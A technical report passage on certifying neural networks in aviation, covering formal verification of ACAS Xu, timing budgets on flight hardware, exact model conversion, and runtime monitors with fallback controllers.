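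Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. The judges marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple way to check a claim that none exists. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

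In a level C project, a verifier whose output nobody checks would need qualification at TQL-5. Running a second, independently written verifier would be a sensible extra precaution.

### From one output to a whole flight

Property 3 requires that a network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. A network that satisfies it could still advise a turn too late, or reverse the turn a few seconds later. Zheng and colleagues argue that a proof about a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. Here the requirement is that the two aircraft stay apart.

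Closed-loop verification checks this by alternating between the network and the motion of the aircraft:

1. Start with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds.
2. Bound the network's scores to find every instruction it could give in that set.
3. Calculate where the aircraft could be one second later under each of those instructions.
4. If any of the new positions is a collision, investigate it. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

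If two instructions remain possible at each one-second step, there are 1,024 possible sequences after ten seconds. A verifier can keep the number down by merging similar sets of possible positions, but the merged sets may include positions the aircraft could never reach. A predicted collision may therefore be a false alarm, but a proof that no collision occurs is still valid.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used this kind of analysis to verify HCAS and VCAS, the simplified open-source systems. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that ACAS Xu itself had still not been proved to prevent collisions from every starting position.

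### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that proof for the 45 networks across their full range of speeds. They made the generous assumptions that both aircraft kept a constant speed, the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft with ACAS Xu began every advised turn instantly. They defined a near collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

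They worked backwards from the near collisions, dividing all the possible ones into 1.27 million small regions. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft would have been one second earlier. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs, and ran the network on each. They kept only the states in which the network would have given the instruction that led to the near collision, then went back another second. When a chain of states reached a starting point with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, they replayed it without the rounding.

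The search usually found a near collision in the original networks within a minute. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

A third case points to a likely cause. The advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. The two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

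Bak and Tran proved safety for a limited case, in which the aircraft with ACAS Xu flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes and applies only to the version with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original networks. Most drones fly far more slowly than these speeds.

Random simulation found fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. In 150 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, about one in 88,000 ended in a near collision. In those near collisions, the aircraft with ACAS Xu never flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, simulation found about one near collision in 21 million encounters. None of these figures estimates the risk in service, because the simulations sampled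 speeds and angles uniformly rather than as they occur in real traffic.

The study covers only early prototypes. It also analysed the networks without the original table, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from compression. It assumed perfect sensors and instant turns. The networks failed even under these favourable conditions, which makes the negative result more convincing, but the proof of safety is weaker because real sensors and aircraft don't meet them.

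### How far a proof can be trusted

Camera images are the hardest case, because nobody can define the set of all images that show a runway. Engineers usually prove properties for slight changes to each pixel of a given image instead. One competition benchmark covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A shadow across a taxiway changes many pixels by a large amount, so a proof limited to slight changes would not have revealed TaxiNet's problem with shadows.

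A partial solution is to attach a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading. Engineers can then state the property in metres and degrees. The 2026 competition included a taxiing controller of this kind, with two other inputs that represented changes in the surroundings. Several verifiers settled all 60 cases. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so developers still have to test the controller on real images.

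Rounding is a subtler problem, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while computers round almost every result. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. It rebuilt its equations whenever accumulated error exceeded one in a million, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

The 2026 competition needed rules for borderline results. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated input set. If its output violates the property only when the judges allow an error of 0.0001, they accept the counterexample but don't use it to reject another tool's proof.

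Developers can allow for rounding errors by proving a stronger property than they need. If rounding could change each score by 0.0001, they could require the forbidden instruction to lose by at least 0.001. Bak and Tran instead run the network on every grid point, which avoids reasoning about its arithmetic. With either method, the developer must also check for numerical differences on the aircraft's computer.

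Models of the aircraft and its sensors are approximate too. A real aircraft has to bank before it turns, and a remote pilot may take several seconds to respond. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, a 5-second delay brings the aircraft 4,000 feet closer together.

Engineers can include this uncertainty in the proof, for example by allowing any turn rate from 2° to 4° per second and any delay up to 5 seconds. According to Bak and Tran, an earlier method for HCAS could handle sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. That analysis took 227 processor hours, even with each aircraft's speed fixed. Wider ranges make a proof slower and more likely to fail, and flight tests still have to show that the real aircraft stays within them.

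The amount of computation needed to verify large networks remains a serious objection. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance in which no method was both complete (able in principle to settle every case) and practical at large scale. Even on small-image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the tool that won the 2026 competition had failed to settle 5% of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

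Proof suits small networks with a few measured inputs much better than it suits camera systems, so a developer can limit what must be proved by dividing the task between two networks. For example, a large network could find the intruder in a camera image, and a small one could choose the manoeuvre. Engineers could then prove properties of the small network and test the large one statistically. If a proof fails in only a few regions of the input space, the original table can supply the answers there.

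### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no original table to compare its outputs with. It learns from rewards, usually in a simulator.

A high reward does not show that the controller is safe. Suppose the controller loses 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for a turn that would prevent it. It then scores highest by ignoring every encounter with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near collision. Training could succeed completely and still produce a controller that takes unacceptable risks, so the developer needs a safety requirement that does not depend on the reward.

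Engineers can verify the frozen controller with the same methods as any other network. One approach is to choose a region of safe states and prove that, from every state in the region, the next state is also in it. A vehicle that starts inside can then never leave, so engineers don't have to follow a whole flight second by second.

For example, suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Each steering correction leaves 80% of the previous distance, and errors in the controller add up to 0.2 m. From 1.5 m away, the next distance is at most

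0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.4 m

so the aircraft stays within the limit. The calculation also shows that the controller's errors can add at most 0.3 m, which gives engineers a precise property to prove about the network.

The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Two verifiers also settled all 80 cases about the stability of a four-rotor drone. In those cases, a small neural network approximated the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

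European guidance on these controllers is still only a proposal, set out in EASA's 2026 draft concept paper. The draft also covers symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic.

Developers would be wise to keep a record of the reward, the simulator and the training scenarios, and to test the finished controller in a different simulator. A controller can learn to exploit a simulator's errors. If the training simulator has no gusts, for example, the controller may learn to fly closer to obstacles than is safe in real wind.

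### When an offline model merits a proof

Many offline models, such as one that searches for unusual landing approaches, have no exact definition of a correct answer against which to prove their output. A proof becomes worthwhile when a network replaces a calculation and people use its results without redoing the calculation.

Suppose engineers train a network to estimate the peak stress in a wing spar because the full calculation takes hours. If they use it to choose among five designs, they can run the full calculation on the chosen design. But when they set fatigue limits from its estimates for 100,000 combinations of loads, they can't realistically check every estimate this way, so a proof that the network never underestimates the stress by more than 5% would be valuable.

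Even if a verifier cannot handle the calculation that a network replaces, it can sometimes check the network's output against simpler rules. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues included networks that replace a calculation of the best way to run a power grid. The verifiers checked whether the predicted solutions could break limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line, by more than a set amount. The best tool settled 68 of 69 cases.

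Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties require the estimate to move in the right direction. For example, signs of more wear must never lengthen the predicted life. Seven verifiers settled all 62 cases and found 17 counterexamples. Such a proof can rule out an absurd prediction, but it can't show that a bearing with a predicted 200 hours left will last that long.

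## Running the model on time on flight hardware

A late steering command can send an aircraft off course even if the estimate behind it was correct. In safety-critical work, a prediction therefore has to be both correct and on time, as *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) puts it. Correctness and timing need separate evidence, because a frozen network can give identical answers on every run and still take longer on some runs than others. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical software and proposes measuring both before approval.

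### Latency, jitter and worst-case execution time

Latency is the time from an input to the output it produces. Jitter is the variation in latency from one run to the next. Worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on a given processor, across all inputs and hardware states.

A low average processing time can hide dangerous delays. Suppose a network processes 50 images a second and must finish each within 20 milliseconds (ms). It normally takes 10 ms, but one image in 10,000 takes 60 ms. The average is 10.005 ms, well under the limit, but the network misses its deadline about 18 times an hour.

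The longest time seen in a test is more useful, but it may still be too low. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) timed an image network on a four-core processor. One step took about 500,000 processor cycles in nine runs and 1.02 million in the tenth. A test of only nine runs could easily have missed the slow one and recorded a maximum about half as long. Engineers therefore try to calculate an upper limit on the running time from the program and a model of the processor, or add a margin to the measurements.

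### How delay makes a control loop unstable

When an aircraft weaves across the centreline, the autopilot steers against the weave, but each correction lags a little. If the lag reaches half a cycle of the weave, the autopilot pushes left when it should push right, and the weaving grows.

Control engineers measure this lag as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. At the crossover frequency, a disturbance returns the same size after one trip round the loop. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take at that frequency before the total reaches 180° and the oscillation sustains itself. Designers often aim for a phase margin of 45° to 60°.

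A pure delay adds lag equal to the frequency times the delay. For a crossover frequency of 3 radians a second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is

3 × 0.2 = 0.6 radians ≈ 34°

A loop designed with a margin of 60° would have 26° left and take longer to settle. A loop designed with a margin of 30° would become unstable, even if the network's estimates were all perfect. In a slower loop, with a crossover of 0.5 radians a second, the same delay would reduce the margin by only 6°.

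Engineers can also start with the phase margin they can give up and calculate how much delay that allows. In the faster loop, giving up 0.3 radians (17°) allows 0.1 seconds. This calculation assumes a constant delay. A loop that is stable at every fixed delay up to 0.1 seconds may still become unstable when the delay varies, so engineers should also simulate the jitter.

### A time budget from camera to steering

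The system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown must complete every step, from sensing the runway to steering the aircraft, within those 0.1 seconds (100 ms). The figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next image, at 50 images a second | 20 ms |
| Expose the image and read it out | 10 ms |
| Crop the image and transfer it, in the camera's own hardware | 8 ms |
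| Run the neural network | 14 ms |
| Calculate the position and check that it is plausible | 4 ms |
| Wait for the databus and send the result to the autopilot | 12 ms |
| Calculate the steering command | 4 ms |
| Wait for the actuator to start moving | 18 ms |
| **Total** | **90 ms** |

The network takes less than a sixth of the total time, so doubling its speed would save only 7 ms. A camera taking 100 images a second would save 10 ms, but the flight computer would then have to process each image in 10 ms, and it currently needs 18 ms to run the network and calculate the position.

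Adding up the longest times is pessimistic, because they will rarely coincide, but it is the right way to set a limit that the system must never exceed. The remaining 10 ms is a reserve for anything the table omits. A pilot needs seconds to respond, which is too long for this budget, but any fallback needs time to detect a missing answer and take over.

A timestamp on each image helps the autopilot correct for delay. If an estimate is 70 ms old, the autopilot can calculate roughly how far the aircraft has moved since the image was taken and adjust for it. The correction is only as good as the autopilot's model of the aircraft's motion, and it can't help if no estimate arrives.

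### Fixing the meaning of every operation

Developers train networks in software such as PyTorch or Keras, which is too large and changes too often for a flight computer. They usually export the trained model to a file that lists its operations, connections and weights in a form other software can read. The most common format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). Programmers or tools then turn the file into flight code.

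Two programmers can follow the same file and get different results, depending on how much it specifies. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail:

- **Mathematics:** the formula for each operation, with exact numbers.
- **Number format:** for example, 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so the description has to state what 127 + 1 gives.
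- **Order of calculation:** in 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first.
- **Hardware:** which instructions and registers the processor uses, and when it rounds.

ONNX provides most of the first level but falls short of the second because it doesn't define what happens when a number goes out of range. Its definitions also change. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 18 versions of its operator set, with 217 updates to existing operations. A developer therefore has to record which version a model uses.

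The ambiguity also affects formal proofs. Most verifiers read ONNX files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a proposed standard for stating the properties to prove, notes that ONNX still has no formal definition of its meaning. If a verifier and a code generator interpret an operation differently, a proof about the file may not hold for the code that runs on the aircraft.

### Setting a tolerance for the converted model

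Reproducing a trained model exactly is expensive, so Valot and colleagues propose sharing the permitted error between the model and its conversion. For any input,

|flight output − truth| ≤ |trained output − truth| + |flight output − trained output|

They applied this to an early version of a helicopter weight estimator. The designers allowed an average error of 0.07 on the model's output scale, and the trained model's average error was 0.053, which left 0.017 for the conversion. The team repeated the calculation for seven other measures of accuracy. The strictest left 0.008, so that became the tolerance. Checking it only requires comparing the model's outputs before and after conversion, without knowing any helicopter's true weight.

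Compression is the main reason to accept a difference between the trained model and the version that runs on flight hardware. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory the weights need, but the effect on the model's outputs depends on which 16-bit format is used.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on a flight processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
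| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (bfloat16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Although both formats use 16 bits per number, FP16 passed and bfloat16 failed because bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits. Only the first row's results come from a flight processor; the rest come from an ordinary server.

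These are the largest differences found over 4,288 test samples, and Valot and colleagues concede that a test set may not be enough for this purpose. A formal proof could cover the whole input range. In networks that choose between instructions, even a tiny difference can turn "weak left" into "weak right" when the two scores are almost equal. Developers of these networks should therefore count how many decisions change, as well as measure how much the scores change.

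The developer also has to keep the comparison up to date. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants an impact analysis whenever the flight hardware or the development environment changes, to determine which evidence has to be produced again.

### Generating code with a predictable run time

*ACETONE*, a code generator that French researchers introduced in 2022, turns a description of a trained network into C code designed for timing analysis. It handles feed-forward networks, in which data pass from layer to layer without looping back. Each layer becomes a set of loops with a fixed number of steps. The program reserves memory for each layer's results before it starts, so an analyst can calculate the total in advance. A separate tool, OTAWA, can calculate an upper limit on the run time.

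The first version used one processor core. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, from Airbus, ONERA and the University of Toulouse, extended it to several. Their version fixes before flight which core runs each layer and when the cores exchange data. On a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, four cores reduced the calculated limit by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. Two early layers account for 83% of the work, and the schedule did not divide them. In the part that could run in parallel, the calculated gain was 46%, but the measured gain was 31%, partly because cores had to wait for each other to collect data.

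On the real four-core board, the whole network took 2.22 billion cycles. At 1 GHz, that would be about 2.2 seconds per image, roughly 160 times the 14 ms in the steering budget. Even if the run time is predictable, it is far too long, so a developer would need a much smaller network or a faster kind of chip.

The calculated limits also don't apply to that board, because OTAWA did not support its processor and the team calculated them for a different ARM chip. They indicate how much time the parallel version should save, but not the longest time it could take on the board.

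### Multicore processors

Cores on one chip usually share memory and the connections to it. When several cores need the same memory at once, some have to wait, so software on one core can slow down an unrelated program on another. In the GoogLeNet test, loading the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores did it at the same time.

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) describes an accepted way to handle this interference, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) has essentially the same objectives. Both apply when a chip has at least two active cores and either the chip or any software on it is at level A, B or C. The applicant identifies each channel through which programs could interfere with each other, shows that the protection against it works, and shows that every program has time to finish while all the others are running.

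The amount of testing depends on how well the platform separates the programs. If the platform guarantees that no program can use more than its share of time, memory and other resources, the applicant may determine each program's worst-case execution time (WCET) separately. Otherwise, any program still exposed to interference must be tested on the real chip with all the other software running. EASA considers simulation less likely to reveal errors, because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary.

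Level C applicants have fewer objectives to meet. For example, they don't have to verify that the combined demand stays within the chip's capacity, and they can sometimes skip the interference analysis if they test all the software together. Regulators currently limit machine learning to level C, but the highest level of any software on the chip determines which objectives apply. Adding a level C network to a chip that already runs level A software therefore means meeting the full set, so a separate processor may be cheaper.

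### Graphics chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) run large networks much faster because they do thousands of calculations at once, but their timing is hard to bound. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) explains that software can submit tasks in a fixed order, but the GPU's own scheduler determines the order in which simultaneous tasks run. Analysts can't see how the scheduler chooses that order, so they have to make pessimistic assumptions.

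The CPU that starts each GPU task also adds jitter. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) tested five networks on a workstation graphics card. Even with a CPU core reserved for starting GPU tasks, other programs caused occasional long delays. These delays did not appear in repeated runs when the GPU controlled the loop itself, but repeated runs don't establish the worst-case delay. *MultiVic* (2025) instead proposes a multicore chip designed to run neural networks with predictable timing.

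The multicore guidance exempts a graphics processor controlled by another core, but only if conventional avionics databuses are the sole link between the two. On a plain reading, the exemption would not cover a chip whose graphics processor shares memory with its main cores. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues judge that aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators, and see ordinary multicore processors as the quickest solution for small and medium-sized neural networks.

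### A weight estimator on helicopter computers

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up the weights of the aircraft, crew, fuel and payload and use a very conservative total. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) put a neural network on two existing avionics processors to estimate the weight at take-off. Its inputs are 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, assumed level C, with functions such as on-board alerts in mind.

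The team required the network to run in less than 1 ms, which is 900,000 cycles on the 900 MHz NXP T1042 and 300,000 on the 300 MHz Texas Instruments TMS570. Sensor readings arrive only every 500 ms, so the limit is meant to leave processor time for other software, not to keep a control loop stable. The fastest version used 16-bit integers on the T1042, and the team concluded that speed was not a constraint for this function. They measured run times but did not calculate the worst-case execution time, which would need margins for memory delays and the effects of other cores.

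The team also adapted the network to the hardware by replacing functions that require exponentials with simple limits that set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This saves time and keeps intermediate values from growing out of range. It also produces a different model, which may need further training to recover its accuracy.

For this version, they required the flight code to match the trained model bit for bit. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format matched on the test set. (The 16-bit versions were presumably compared with a 16-bit copy of the trained model.) The ninth used an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds in one step and rounds once instead of twice. The result is usually slightly more accurate, but not identical. A stricter compiler setting turned the instruction off and restored the match.

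With exact replication, accuracy results for the trained model also apply to the flight version. The average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, or 190 kg for a 10-tonne helicopter, against a limit of 3%.

The weights are in a separate data file, so engineers can retrain the model without changing the code, as long as the new weights stay within a stated range. They still have to retest its accuracy. Some processors store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the training computer, so they can misread the file. A weight of 1.0 read in the wrong order becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is practically zero.

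### SONNX, a stricter model format

The team designed the estimator's calculations in Scade, a tool with a qualified code generator, and checked the design against the ONNX file by inspection. That check can only be as precise as ONNX's definitions. SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group within the ONNX community, is writing more precise definitions for critical systems. Critical Software, a member of the group, lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA as fellow members in its announcement *Dependable AI*. Jenn says in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, that the group aims to meet industrial and safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard.

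*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* contains some of the group's first results. The researchers describe each operation, such as addition, in words, in mathematics and through examples. They then write a formal definition and a concrete implementation, prove that the two agree, and extract C code. Critical Software suggests using this code as a reference. A developer could run the same inputs through it and through faster flight code, then investigate any difference. The published work covers only some operations, and its example network is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning.

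Valot and colleagues call the approach promising but have two objections, although Valot also co-wrote a paper on SONNX. They consider it a proprietary format that few machine-learning developers use, which is hard to reconcile with Jenn's stated aim. Their second objection, which seems stronger, is that if the format fixes the exact algorithm for each operation, programmers can't rearrange the calculation to suit a particular chip, and the code runs more slowly. A developer might accept slower code in return for exact results, but perhaps not with 14 ms to process each image. The approach also depends on qualified tools that can read and write the format.

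### Why offline analysis needs records more than speed

Engineers on the ground can also use the helicopter's estimated weight to calculate how much life remains in mechanical parts. Safety is unaffected if that calculation takes ten minutes instead of one. But if an engineer extends a part's life because of the result and a crack appears two years later, a colleague may need to reproduce that result.

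To reproduce a model's output, the organisation has to keep the input data, the model's weights, the code, and the versions of every library and file format. It should also record the processor and number format. Some GPU calculations add numbers in an order that varies between runs, so even the same computer may not produce exactly the same output twice.

Small differences can matter when people act on a ranking. Suppose the overnight engine model scores two engines at 0.81203 and 0.81201, and mechanics have time to inspect only one. A library update that changes the scores by 0.00003 could reverse the order. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but without a record of the update, nobody could explain why the order changed.

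## Adding monitors and a fallback

Testing and proof leave some of a model's errors undiscovered, so developers also need a way to stop those errors from causing harm in flight. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks what the model proposes, or what the aircraft is doing, against a safe limit. A simpler fallback function takes over before the aircraft crosses that limit. Engineers develop the monitor and the fallback by conventional methods, so the safety argument depends mainly on them rather than on the model.

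Suppose a neural network guides a drone along a valley. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command, such as "descend at 20 m/s".
2. The monitor reads the drone's height and speed from trusted sensors and works out whether the fallback could still keep the drone clear of the ground.
3. If the fallback has room to spare, a switch passes the network's command to the autopilot. Otherwise it passes on the fallback's command, which here is a straight climb.
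4. Once the drone is well clear of the ground, the monitor may return control to the network.

The method is attractive for machine learning mainly because the monitor works without any explanation of the network's mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of critical components. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they try to reduce the need to trust the learned part.

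### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea is older than neural networks in aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture for control systems. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, highly assured one that protects it. In 2001, Lui Sha applied Simplex to aerospace and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". By 2013, US Air Force researchers were calling the approach "run time assurance".

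The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still intended mainly for uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. It allows several monitors and fallbacks in one system, with a rule for choosing between them if they disagree.

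The standard also requires a function that checks incoming data before the monitor or fallback uses them. For example, if the drone's measured height jumps by 500 m in a tenth of a second, this function should reject the reading, because no drone can climb that fast.

A developer can use the model only where at least one monitor can detect its misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The drone's monitor might need a terrain map, and its fallback might need a speed of at least 25 m/s to climb. The drone would then have to stay inside the mapped area and fly at 25 m/s or faster, even if the model also flies it well in unmapped areas or at lower speeds.

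Nagarajan and colleagues say the monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect. For a level A function, all three would be level A, which is consistent with the earlier pairing of a level A monitor with an independent level C model. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) also suggests using conventional safety monitors to make the AI component less critical.

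Developers may also be able to retrain the model after approval without repeating as much of the certification work, because the monitor and fallback stay the same. However, ASTM warns that designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed model. A poor model would also trigger the fallback often, which is itself risky.

### Deciding when to switch

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. ASTM therefore distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The distance between them has to be large enough to allow for everything that happens from when the aircraft crosses the threshold until it recovers.

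For height above terrain, the threshold is

h(switch) = h(limit) + vt + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the speed at which the aircraft and the ground are approaching each other, t is the delay before the fallback takes effect, a is the fallback's upward acceleration, and e allows for errors in the measured height and the map. The aircraft loses vt during the delay and v²/(2a) while the fallback stops the descent.

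Suppose the drone is descending at 20 m/s and must stay at least 30 m above the ground. The monitor needs up to 0.1 seconds to reach its next check and 0.2 seconds to confirm the problem. The switch takes 0.1 seconds and the drone takes 0.6 seconds to respond, for a total of 1 second. If the fallback can accelerate upwards at 5 m/s² and the height may be wrong by 10 m, the threshold is

30 + 20 × 1 + 20²/(2 × 5) + 10 = 100 m

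If the monitor acted only at 80 m, the drone could descend to 10 m in the worst case. The table shows how the threshold changes when one condition is different.

| Condition | Height lost during the delay | Height lost while stopping the descent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20 m | 40 m | 100 m |
| Network steepens the descent at 4 m/s² during the delay | 22 m | 58 m | 120 m |
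| Delay of 3 seconds | 60 m | 40 m | 140 m |
| Half the upward acceleration | 20 m | 80 m | 140 m |
| Ground rises 10% while the drone flies forward at 70 m/s | 27 m | 73 m | 140 m |
| Twice the descent rate | 40 m | 160 m | 240 m |

The second row matters especially for a neural network. The network still controls the drone during the delay, so the developer has to assume it gives the worst command the autopilot would accept.

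A fixed threshold has to cover the worst conditions. If the drone can descend at up to 40 m/s, the fixed threshold is 240 m, and the monitor will interrupt many safe descents at 20 m/s. Calculating the threshold in flight avoids this, but it takes computing time and needs its own assurance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes a compromise in which engineers work out before use how well each fallback controller can recover, and the vehicle combines that information with its current situation. In three test runs of one configuration, the vehicle stayed within 1 m of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for no more than about a second.

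The monitor also needs a separate threshold for returning control. If both thresholds were 100 m, the network might make the drone descend again as soon as it regained control, and control would alternate between the network and the fallback. Returning control only above 150 m, for example, would reduce this switching. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control switches.

### Comparing types of monitor

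A terrain monitor checks the aircraft's state. It can catch any error that brings the aircraft too close to the ground, but it reacts only when danger is near. It also needs a trustworthy measurement of the state, which is hard to get when the model measures something that no other sensor can.

Other monitors check the model's output before the aircraft acts on it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. A neural network predicts where the runway's corners are in an image and how uncertain each prediction is. Software finds the aircraft position that best fits the predicted corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position. If the predicted and calculated corners differ by too much for the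 stated uncertainties, the monitor rejects the result.

The monitor can check the predicted corners because they contain more information than the software needs to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns. One misplaced corner therefore usually produces an impossible runway shape. But if the network found the corners of an identical parallel runway, the shape would be right and the monitor would accept it. Valentin and colleagues also warn against relying on the network's uncertainty estimate alone, because it may assign high confidence to badly wrong predictions on unfamiliar images.

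A third approach is to look for unfamiliar input. This could give the earliest warning, since the monitor can reject an image before the model processes it. However, unfamiliar images are not always the ones the model gets wrong.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measured how much this matters for runway detection. The researchers tested a small detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted a detection as correct only if it closely matched the runway's true outline. By this standard, the detector failed on about 20% of the images. They then added three simple monitors. The percentages below follow from their published results.

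| Monitor | What it checks | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whether the aircraft's position and angles are inside the ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input | Whether the image's brightness, colour saturation and detail resemble the training images | 20% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | Whether values inside the network resemble those from correct detections | 20% | 8% |
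| All three together | | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the overall benefit was small. The error rate among the images they accepted was about 18%, compared with 20% if the same number of images had been rejected at random. The monitor of model behaviour was the most selective. The other two rejected correct and incorrect results at almost the same rate.

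The results changed when the researchers degraded the images. With slight random noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16% of errors. The monitor of model behaviour did worst under the heaviest noise, where it caught 6% of errors while the detector failed on 82% of images. The noise probably disturbed the internal values that this monitor used.

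The study used basic monitors to illustrate the differences, so better ones may perform much better. It still concludes that the systems would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use. For now, a developer can use an unfamiliar-input monitor as an extra warning but can't assume it will catch most of a vision model's errors.

### Replacing wrong answers with a safety net

If engineers know the right answer for every input, they can find, before flight, the inputs the network gets wrong. A safety net stores the correct answers for those inputs in a small table. In flight, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The aircraft needs no extra distance to recover because the table corrects the answer before anyone acts on it.

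Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance systems. They ran each network on every point in the original tables and saved the points it got wrong.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
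| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. The system needs only one answer a second, and computing one took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, though flight hardware would be slower.

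The method avoids the usual problem of generalisation because the task is to memorise a known table. Christensen and colleagues therefore trained and tested the networks on the same data. A network that reproduces the table less accurately only needs a larger set of corrections.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real encounters usually fall between points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 bearing values, on average 9° apart, so rounding can change a bearing by several degrees. The original system blends the scores of neighbouring points instead. An earlier safety net covered continuous regions by formal proof, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time input.

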